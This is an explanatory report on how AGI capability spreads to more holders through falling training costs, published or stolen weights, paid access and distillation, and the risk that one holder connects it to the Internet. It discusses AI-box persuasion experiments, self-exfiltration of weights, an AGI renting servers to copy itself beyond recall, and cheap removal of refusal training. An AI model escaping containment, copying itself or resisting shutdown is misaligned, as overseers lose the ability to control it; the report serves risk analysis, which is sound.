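# The spread of AGI technology and the risk that someone connects an AGI to the Internet

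## What is the worry about AGI spreading and being connected to the Internet?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. Several of the largest technology companies are trying to build one. A careful developer might keep its AGI on machines isolated from outside networks and study it there. But the knowledge and hardware would continue to spread, and other groups would acquire similarly powerful systems. Eventually one of them would connect its system to the Internet, by accident or because Internet access makes the system more useful. If that system were capable enough and pursued the wrong goals, people might be unable to switch it off.

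The worry combines a claim about how technology spreads with a claim about what an AI system could do online. The evidence for one is much better than the evidence for the other, and a person can accept one claim and reject the other.

### Terms

Definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, defines it more loosely as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people typically do. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), a guest essay against releasing such systems, quotes both and suggests reading the "A" as "autonomous", meaning a system that works at expert level without supervision. That reading is useful here because a system that carries out plans poses more of a problem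 online than one that only answers questions.

Present-day AI systems are models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights against data until the model's outputs improve. Running the model means giving it an input and using the finished weights to calculate an output. Training and running a model both take compute, which is computing work measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, is very expensive. But the finished weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without paying to train it again.

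It matters a great deal who has a model's weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells or grants access to the model, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. In this report, a holder is an actor who has a model's weights and can decide what the model connects to. A company that sells a million customers access to its closed model is still the only holder, and it can watch how customers use the model and cut them off. If it publishes the weights, there may be thousands of holders by the end of the week, and it can't cut off any of them. Proliferation is the growth over time in the number and variety of actors who can build, hold or use a capability.

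Containment means preventing an AI system from affecting anything outside a chosen computer environment. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes what a container for testing an AGI would have to do. Blocking Internet access is the most obvious requirement, but it is not enough. The container should also stop the system from tampering with the logs that researchers read, halt it if it accesses parts of the computer it has no reason to use, and let the researchers restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards.

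### The argument in steps

With these terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. Over time, more holders come to have AI of any given capability.
2. Isolation protects people only while every one of those holders maintains it.
3. A sufficiently capable and badly aimed system that reaches the Internet may be impossible to recall.
4. Therefore a single holder can create a risk for everyone.

The claim that capability spreads to more holders is empirical and the easiest to check. Researchers can count who trains models of a given strength, who has the weights, and how long followers take to catch up. But the claim could turn out false for AGI. If an AGI took so much compute that only two or three firms could afford one, and those firms guarded their weights well, the number of holders would stay small for a long time.

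Every copy of an AGI has to be isolated, because isolating one copy does nothing to contain another. How long the holders will keep their copies isolated is an empirical question, and there are reasons for doubt. Cutting a data centre off from outside networks significantly burdens the people who work there, as Babcock and colleagues note, and developers may create unintended connections to get round a technical problem. Isolation can therefore fail without malice, and the more holders there are, the more likely it is to fail for at least one of them.

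The argument depends mostly on its least settled claim, that people could not recall an escaped system. This claim assumes that the system is capable enough and has harmful goals. It might have such goals because training failed to instil the ones the developer wanted, or because someone who holds a copy wants a dangerous system or removes its safety training for fun. According to AI Frontiers, removing the safety features from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, costs about $200 in server fees.

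The essay argues that recall might fail because an AGI could open a cryptocurrency wallet, rent servers and run copies of itself on them, so that shutting down one machine would leave the others running. It compares such a system to the cane toad and the kudzu vine, species that people introduced into undefended places and could not get rid of afterwards. The comparison is limited because kudzu lives on sunlight and soil, whereas a copy of a large model needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity, whose owners may notice. How much protection that gives depends on how capable the system is. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents reached live outside systems are relevant, but none of them settles the question for an AGI.

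The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that nobody else's defences would limit the damage. If well-secured networks and better-behaved AGIs could track down a rogue one, a single holder's mistake might seriously harm many people without putting everyone at risk. People who accept every numbered step can still disagree about this assumption, and it is often what they actually disagree about.

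### What "connected" can mean

The phrase "connected to the Internet" covers at least three situations.

A model that can only read web pages can still affect the outside world, because a computer has to send a request to fetch a page. The address in the request can carry a message, and some websites change something when a request arrives. As early as 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, wrote in his rules for a role-playing test of AI confinement that a real AI could obviously use an "input-only" connection to get loose if it can send arbitrary page requests.

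A model may be able to use tools to act on outside systems, for example by sending an email, filling in a form, running code on a rented server or paying a bill. Its weights can stay in the developer's data centre throughout, in which case the developer can end the session, but this does not undo what the model has already done.

An AGI could also spread if someone copied its weights from the machine that stores them. A thief could take the file or an employee could leak it, even if the model had no access to tools. A sufficiently capable system might itself transmit its weights to an outside machine, which researchers call self-exfiltration.

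Whether an AGI can be recalled depends mostly on where its weights are. Cutting the power stops the model if the weights are all in one place, but not once a copy is running on hardware outside the holder's control. An agent with broad access to tools might be able to use them to copy its weights elsewhere, so a holder who grants that access cannot assume the weights are secure. Theft is hardly a concern with an open-weight model, because the developer has already handed out copies before anyone connects one to the Internet.

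### From one box to many

Early discussions were about whether superhuman machines could be safely confined. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed surrounding them with rules or physical confinement, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement was impractical. He asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, he argued, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. This is a thought experiment, and it assumes that the machine thinks far faster than its guards. Vinge also argued, without assuming such a gap, that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals. Competition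 would therefore favour the dangerous machines, and laws against building them would merely ensure that someone else got them first.

In two tests in 2002, Yudkowsky played an AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. A volunteer played the gatekeeper in a text chat for at least two hours and would be paid $10, later $20, if the AI stayed in. According to Babcock and colleagues, Yudkowsky talked gatekeepers into releasing him, and other people later repeated the result. This evidence is thin. Yudkowsky himself calls the results strictly anecdotal, and the rules keep the conversations secret, so outsiders cannot tell what persuaded the gatekeepers or whether it would work on anyone else.

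Another idea was to limit how the AI can communicate with the outside world. *Thinking inside the box* (2012) examines an "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions, and finds considerable difficulties even with this restriction. The philosopher David Chalmers held that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless", and the survey *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats his remark. Such a system would be pointless because nobody can learn anything from it if no information gets out.

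The same survey reports a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. Proofs of this kind usually rely on the halting problem. For example, a program might carry out an arbitrary calculation and then do harm if the calculation ever finishes. A perfect harm-checker would have to determine whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do this. The survey points out that the result covers arbitrary programs and leaves open whether engineers could verify a particular system that they had designed to be verifiable.

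Not everyone in this literature thought containment was hopeless. Babcock and colleagues believed developers could make considerable progress by layering existing security techniques and adding a few new components. Even if they were right, good containers would reduce the risk only from the systems inside them.

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons why he expects AGI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that developers cannot just decide not to build it, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He claims that two years after the leading actor is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. If all the powerful actors held back together, he argues, their restraint "just delays this time limit", and only a complete halt in hardware and software progress across the whole Earth would remove the limit. He also argues that building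 a weak, safe system doesn't help, because it would not stop a later developer from building a strong one.

Yudkowsky does not explain how he arrived at the two years or the five actors, and they are better read as an illustration than as a forecast. His argument does not depend on them, or on the essay's most vivid scenario, in which a system with Internet access emails DNA sequences to laboratories and pays an unwitting person to mix the proteins that come back. A reader who finds that scenario far-fetched can still accept that one developer's restraint delays the danger but does not remove it. How much the delay helps depends on what people do with the time, and Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic about that than many who share his premise.

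### Agents as ordinary products

Babcock and colleagues expected that the first AGIs would probably appear in an experimental setting, where a research team would choose how tightly to contain them. But developers now sell agents with Internet access as ordinary products and advertise that access.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, is a good example. OpenAI says that once the model has a goal, it can research a topic online, fill out forms, update records, and install and troubleshoot software largely on its own, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, and took about 40 minutes a task. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to extend access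 from a limited number of organisations to paying ChatGPT subscribers within days.

OpenAI also rates Astra as its first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its internal safety framework. According to Business Standard, the rating means that the model can find unknown vulnerabilities and build working attacks on well-defended systems, largely without help. In response, OpenAI reserved the most dangerous capabilities for a small group of vetted users. This safeguard restricts who may ask the model for what, rather than isolating the model, and OpenAI can enforce it only because no one else has the weights.

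People disagree about whether OpenAI's Astra is an AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people may look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI is here. The researcher Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition, and that Astra meets one or two of the ten points in his own definition. Test scores have not settled the dispute. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a custom setup and 62.7 per cent with the standard one. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the test's organisers do not regard even a perfect score as proof of AGI. Hindustan Times's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined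 term" days before the launch.

Whoever wins this argument, the worry about connection depends on whether a particular system, once online, could break into other machines, pay for hardware and keep copies of itself running while people tried to stop it. A model might be very bad at all of that even if it drafts contracts better than most lawyers. Another might be dangerous despite being mediocre at everything except computer security. With so many agents already online, the practical questions are which systems have enough of these abilities to be dangerous with a given kind of connection, and who can grant that connection.

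## Why can more developers build the same capability each year?

Training a model to a fixed standard gets cheaper every year, so each year more developers can afford it. In 2017, training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a common test set, with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000. In 2021 the same result cost $5. Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in cloud compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

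*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives both examples and presents a simple model of how falling costs change who can build what. The model covers only developers who train their own systems. Copying a finished system is much cheaper.

### The access effect and the performance effect

In the model, a developer's money buys computing operations, which produce some level of performance, such as accuracy on a test. Hardware price performance is the number of operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency is the performance a given number of operations produces. If H converts an investment of i dollars into operations and A converts operations into performance, then performance is p = A(H(i)). Both H and A improve over time.

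The improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more performance, so every developer, including the richest, can build something better than before.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, none of whom can at first build a model with some capability X. After one round of improvements the large investor can, after another the company can too, and eventually so can the individual. By then the large investor has much better models, but the individual's model still has capability X. If that capability is dangerous, something can now go wrong in any of three places.

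The leading developers can lose their advantage if extra performance stops being useful. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more has gained developers little since then.

### From $1 billion to $10 million

Suppose that the first training run to reach some capability costs C0, and that the cost of repeating it falls by a factor of f each year. After t years it costs

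C(t) = C0 / f^t

The time it takes to reach a lower cost C is therefore t = ln(C0/C) / ln(f). If a capability first costs $1 billion, its cost has to fall a hundredfold to reach $10 million, and ln(100) is about 4.6. This takes about 4.2 years at f = 3, 2.6 years at f = 6, and 1.7 years at f = 16. Starting at $10 billion instead would add only about 1.3 years at f = 6.

Gains in hardware and algorithms multiply. If each year better algorithms cut the operations needed to a third and a dollar buys 1.5 times as many operations, then f is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, and the wait is 3.1 years instead of 4.2.

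That hardware figure is close to the recent trend. *Chip performance per dollar*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate uses purchase prices and the peak speeds on specification sheets, so the performance per dollar a developer gets in practice can differ a lot.

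Developers who rent their chips faced higher prices in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year contract for an H100, an older Nvidia chip, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Memory chips are also scarce, and The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that large companies can secure supplies through long-term agreements while smaller ones may have to pay more. This weakens the access effect for the developers it is supposed to help. But at f = 3, a rise of almost 40 per cent in the price of compute sets a follower back by only three to four months, and prices would have to triple every year to cancel the access effect altogether.

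### How fast do algorithms improve?

The best-known older estimate, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024, is that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. They based it on language models from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

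In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a central estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. They combine scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then look at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in a family share a training recipe but differ in compute, so they show how much capability rises with compute alone. Any improvement in frontier models beyond what their extra compute can explain must come from better recipes. The yearly reduction factor is exp(Δb/k), where k measures how much capability rises with the logarithm of compute and Δb is the yearly improvement that compute doesn't explain. With Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, this comes to about 6.

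The weak point is k, because it is estimated from only three model families. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give a factor of 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has a higher estimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks how the minimum compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after a model first reaches it, which is close to what a follower wants to know. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall across levels was a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was a factor of 60. The author expects a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

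These estimates differ partly because the 2024 figure covers only pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, while MIRI's also covers post-training. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by training it to reason at length before it answers. Early reasoning models alone improved results on some benchmarks by about as much as using ten times the compute would have, according to Ho's review of the evidence for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

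The data are also poor. Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and some tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Estimating a trend from only a few models can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can also make the second model look more efficient than it is, because estimates of its compute usually leave out what went into the original model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason.

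Ho's best guess is a factor of 10 per year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Across that interval, the cost of a $1 billion capability would take between 14 months and 6.6 years to fall to $10 million. The evidence that costs fall quickly is fairly good, but it can't support a precise forecast.

### Knowledge, staff and data

The formula treats an improvement as if every developer gets it at once, but followers first have to learn how it works. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues had the impression that by 2023 leading developers' advances were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies, along with leaks and independent rediscovery. They did not measure this, and their observation leaves open how much a departing employee can take along.

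One experiment suggests how much a developer can gain from public knowledge alone. For Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, Patel and Han collected a public model recipe and a public body of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. Over that period, better text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while better recipes cut it by 3.7. Together, the improvements cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year. At that rate, the compute needed would fall a hundredfold in about ten years.

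This is probably too pessimistic. The experiment used at most 10^19 FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, and some improvements help only in larger models. It also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Patel and Han credit reinforcement learning with many of the gains of the last two years.

The importance of data both helps and hinders developers trying to catch up. A public collection of well-filtered text helps everyone who downloads it. But according to Epoch AI's review, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. A developer who knows exactly how the leaders train their models still has to buy or recreate that data.

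### Advances that need scale

Some algorithms help large developers much more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model to see how much each contributed. Together, these improvements explained less than a tenfold gain. Even after including improvements they had not tested, the researchers estimated a total gain of less than 100-fold for small models.

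Gundlach and colleagues found the likely explanation when they varied the amount of compute. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a bigger advantage over an older design, the LSTM, as the models became better. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they attribute a factor of about 350 to this one change of design. Ho points out that the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP and that such projections stretch across about five orders of magnitude.

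If the result holds, past rates of progress are a poor guide to what a follower would save after the first AGI, because the follower has to improve on the recipe that produced that AGI, not on one from 2012. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of modern models can appear to gain 63 per cent a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM and nothing when compared with a standard Transformer. If the first AGI's developer has already used the last big advance, f could drop sharply. MIRI's estimate is some evidence against such a drop, because it is based on comparisons between recent models and still shows fast progress.

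Large advances may also be hard for small developers to discover. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an Epoch AI guest article on a survey of past advances, reports that the biggest ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A small developer may therefore have to wait for a large developer to find the next advance, and then for the secret to get out.

### AI systems that help to build AI

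All these estimates of f come from a period when people did most of the research. An AGI could by definition do much of that research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software that produces the next AI systems, and progress accelerates without new hardware. Safeguards adequate for one generation might then quickly become inadequate for the next.

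Progress would accelerate if each doubling of total research effort more than doubled efficiency, and would gradually slow down if the gain were smaller than that. Ho reports that existing estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. He leans towards thinking that a shortage of compute would hold progress back, but sees about a 15 per cent chance of software becoming 100,000 times more efficient within a year.

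The leading developers would benefit from automated research first. They already have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Automated research could therefore widen their lead for a while, then make an AGI far cheaper for everyone else to build once the methods leaked or the leaders sold access to comparable research systems.

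### One, three and five years after the first AGI

The cost of the first AGI is unknown, and frontier training is still getting more expensive. The safety report estimates that development costs have grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, which would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. The leading developers are spending this money on new capabilities. Existing capabilities get cheaper, so more developers can build them each year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI programmes, concludes that a determined state "can always build last year's model".

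But a higher starting price delays the followers. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which a frontier training run costs $18 billion by 2030, or $38 billion if the memory shortage persists. In the same scenario, developers can match the previous frontier for only about $5 million, but they start from published models and use distillation instead of training from scratch.

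The table applies the formula to several cases. The first two rows assume that the first AGI costs $1 billion and that every follower benefits equally from progress. The other rows show what happens if the first AGI costs more, few improvements remain to be found, or the leaders keep their improvements secret.

| Case | First run | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
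| Central rate of Ho and colleagues, f = 6 | $1 billion | $170 million | $4.6 million | $130,000 |
| Median rate of MIRI, f = 16 | $1 billion | $63 million | $240,000 | $1,000 |
| Costlier first AGI, f = 6 | $18 billion | $3 billion | $83 million | $2.3 million |
| Few improvements left, f = 2 | $1 billion | $500 million | $125 million | $31 million |
| Followers have only public research, f = 1.57 | $1 billion | $640 million | $260 million | $105 million |

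Extending a rate measured over two years to five gives an implausible $1,000 AGI, which is a good reason not to extend it that far. The other figures are more plausible, but estimating how many actors could spend that much takes guesswork. Perhaps a dozen or so companies and governments would spend $500 million or more on a single training run. Several dozen might spend $100 million, several hundred $30 million, and thousands could find a few million.

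On those guesses, if there were secrecy or no further improvements, about a dozen actors could build an AGI after one year and a few dozen after three. After five years, the number would still be only a few dozen if secrecy held, but several hundred if f were 2. If the first AGI cost $18 billion and f were 6, a handful of actors could afford to replicate it after one year, a hundred or more after three, and thousands after five. If it cost $1 billion and f were 6, dozens could afford it within a year and thousands within three.

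Fewer developers would succeed in training an AGI than could afford the training run. The formula covers the cost of the final run but not failed attempts, data or salaries, and Pilz and colleagues note that training on a very large amount of compute is a difficult engineering problem. Followers also need access to the chips, which governments may restrict. On the other hand, all these numbers are for followers that have to train their own AGI, and they would matter very little if someone published or stole the weights of the first one.

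## How do finished models reach other hands?

Anyone who gets hold of a finished model can skip the training run. They might download the weights if the developer has published them, or steal them if it hasn't. They might pay to use the model while the developer keeps the weights. Or they might distil it by training their own model on its answers.

| Route | Who gains what | Cost to the recipient | Do the safeguards come too? | Can the developer take it back? |
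|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Everyone gains the whole model | A free download, plus hardware to run it | Trained refusals do, but holders can remove them; monitoring does not | No |
| Stolen or leaked weights | The thief, and anyone the thief shares with, gains the whole model | The theft, plus hardware to run it | As for published weights | No |
| Distillation | A rival developer gains some of the abilities, in its own model | Thousands to millions of queries, plus training | Mostly not | No, but it can block further queries |
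| Paid access | A customer gains the use of the model | A fee for each use | Yes | Yes, though a banned customer may return under another name |

Other people can get a copy of a finished model only if someone publishes or steals it. Someone who distills the model gets a different one, usually weaker. Paying customers don't get a copy, but they can still connect the model to software that acts on the Internet.

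### Published weights

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models have "no undo button". The developer can take down its own download page, but other people will already have copies and can pass them on indefinitely. The developer also cannot repair those copies remotely, because a model can run on someone else's hardware without contacting its developer. A later version with better safeguards helps only if people who hold copies choose to switch to it.

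Developers often attach licence terms that forbid certain uses, but these are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. A court might punish a company for breaking a licence, but it can't recover every copy of the model.

The developer of a closed model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests, runs separate software that screens requests and answers, and watches accounts for suspicious behaviour. When the developer publishes the weights, it loses the screening and the monitoring, because holders don't have to run either. The model keeps its learned tendency to refuse, but that tendency depends on the weights, like everything else it learned, and holders can change them. Researchers have found that removing refusals takes little money or effort. For Llama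 2, for example, the estimated cost was $200.

Holders can also weaken the safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new data) damaged a model's safety training. Standard tests often missed the damage. A careful company could therefore adapt an open-weight model to its business, test it, and connect it to the Internet without realising that it had become less safe.

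A better protection might be to keep dangerous abilities out of the weights, so that anyone who has the model would need to teach it those abilities. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He also sees promise in new ways to make open models safer, including his company's research on "modular training strategies", according to Hindustan Times. It is less clear how this would work for an AGI, because such a general system would probably have the dangerous abilities too.

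Running a large model still costs money. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, as Elly Rostoum notes in an opinion article for the think tank CEPA. At one byte each, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, many times the memory of any single AI chip, so anyone who wants to run the model has to buy or rent a server full of chips. Most hobbyists can't afford that, but almost all companies can.

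### Leaked and stolen weights

In March 2023, the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had not released to the general public, leaked online. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites this leak and a later one from the French company Mistral, which Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked and could not be recovered. LLaMA is very weak by today's standards, so its leak matters mainly because it shows that a large company can lose control of its weights.

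Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, but the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights.

How far a stolen model spreads depends on who steals it. An intelligence agency would probably keep its copy to itself, which adds one holder, and the developer might never find out. If an employee posts the file online, it spreads as widely as if the developer had published it.

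No theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed in 2026, but this is weak evidence that none happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed knew of attacks by well-resourced states and said the vast majority had never become public.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could enable dangerous cyberattacks, from general release and offered it to a limited number of companies for testing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day, reportedly with the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor. Bloomberg's source said the group used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the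 activity had gone beyond the contractor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems.

According to this account, the group could use the model but never had its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. But the case shows how quickly a restriction can fail once a developer shares a model with even a few selected outside firms.

Thieves may take research secrets instead of weights, which would help a follower train its own model. These secrets are harder to isolate because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that some can be shared in a brief conversation. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

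### RAND's five security levels

RAND identified 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories ranging from software flaws and stolen credentials to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels (SLs) based on which attackers each should be able to stop. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 also meets the requirements of SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
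|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, a programme against insider threats |
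| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from all outside networks, except for copies in production use |

Limits on how fast data can leave are useful because the weights are a large file. At one megabyte a second, a 2.8-terabyte model would take about a month to get out, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of the experts thought this measure extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

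They disagreed even more about the top of the scale. Some believed that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. It also judged that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an Internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. This is a problem for any company that sells access to its best model, because that model has to be online. The SL5 standard is still being worked out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first revision of detailed requirements, came out only in May of that year.

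Leading developers say little about where they stand on RAND's security scale. Anthropic has its own standard, ASL-3, which covers misuse and the theft of model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company introduced the standard with Claude Opus 4. In 2026 Anthropic said that the standard had proved feasible and that the company had been improving the safeguards since their introduction. Google DeepMind's safety framework has recommended security roughly in line with SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's capabilities, but a recommendation doesn't show what is in place. Neither Google nor OpenAI appears to have stated its RAND level in 2026.

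*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a security researcher puts most of them between SL2 and SL3, with a few starting on SL4. The speaker also says that some researchers still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, which SL2 rules out. These are outsiders' judgements rather than audit results, but if they are about right, a leading developer can probably protect its weights from ordinary criminals and not from a capable state that makes stealing them a priority.

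### Paid access

A paying customer sends requests to the developer's servers and gets answers back. RAND estimated in 2024 that the compute for this cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. The developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, and fix a flaw in its filters for every customer at once.

Closing an account may not stop the person using it. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but other services resell it there, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed different customers' requests together. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

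A determined customer can keep using a closed model for some time after the developer has decided to exclude them. But the customer still depends on the developer's servers, so everyone loses access if the developer withdraws the model altogether. Customers keep only what they have already obtained from the model, including any answers that could help to train another one.

### How distillation works

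To distil a strong model, called the teacher, a developer sends it many prompts and records the answers. The developer then trains its own model, the student, to assign high probability to those answers. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and the developer can use the grades to train the student by reinforcement learning.

Training a student model on a teacher model's answers is much cheaper than original research because the student doesn't have to find good solutions by trial and error. The most valuable answers include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to hide much of their models' reasoning. The student mostly acquires the abilities that the prompts bring out, so it isn't a copy of the teacher. It also needs a good deal of general competence to begin with.

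Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible, since a developer collecting answers about programming has no reason to collect refusals too. The student's developer can add its own safeguards, so the danger depends on whether it does. If it publishes the student's weights, nobody can recall them. A closed model's abilities can therefore reach the public even if its developer never released or lost its weights.

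### What the laboratories allege

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns focused on programming, reasoning and tool use, abilities that also make an agent effective online. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Rivals can therefore start learning from a model almost as soon as its developer sells access to it.

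Anthropic says it traced the campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It has since reported campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

The American government joined in that July. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model. The administration claimed that Moonshot had used the results in Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who replied that there was no evidence for this, some of whom pointed to K3's technical innovations.

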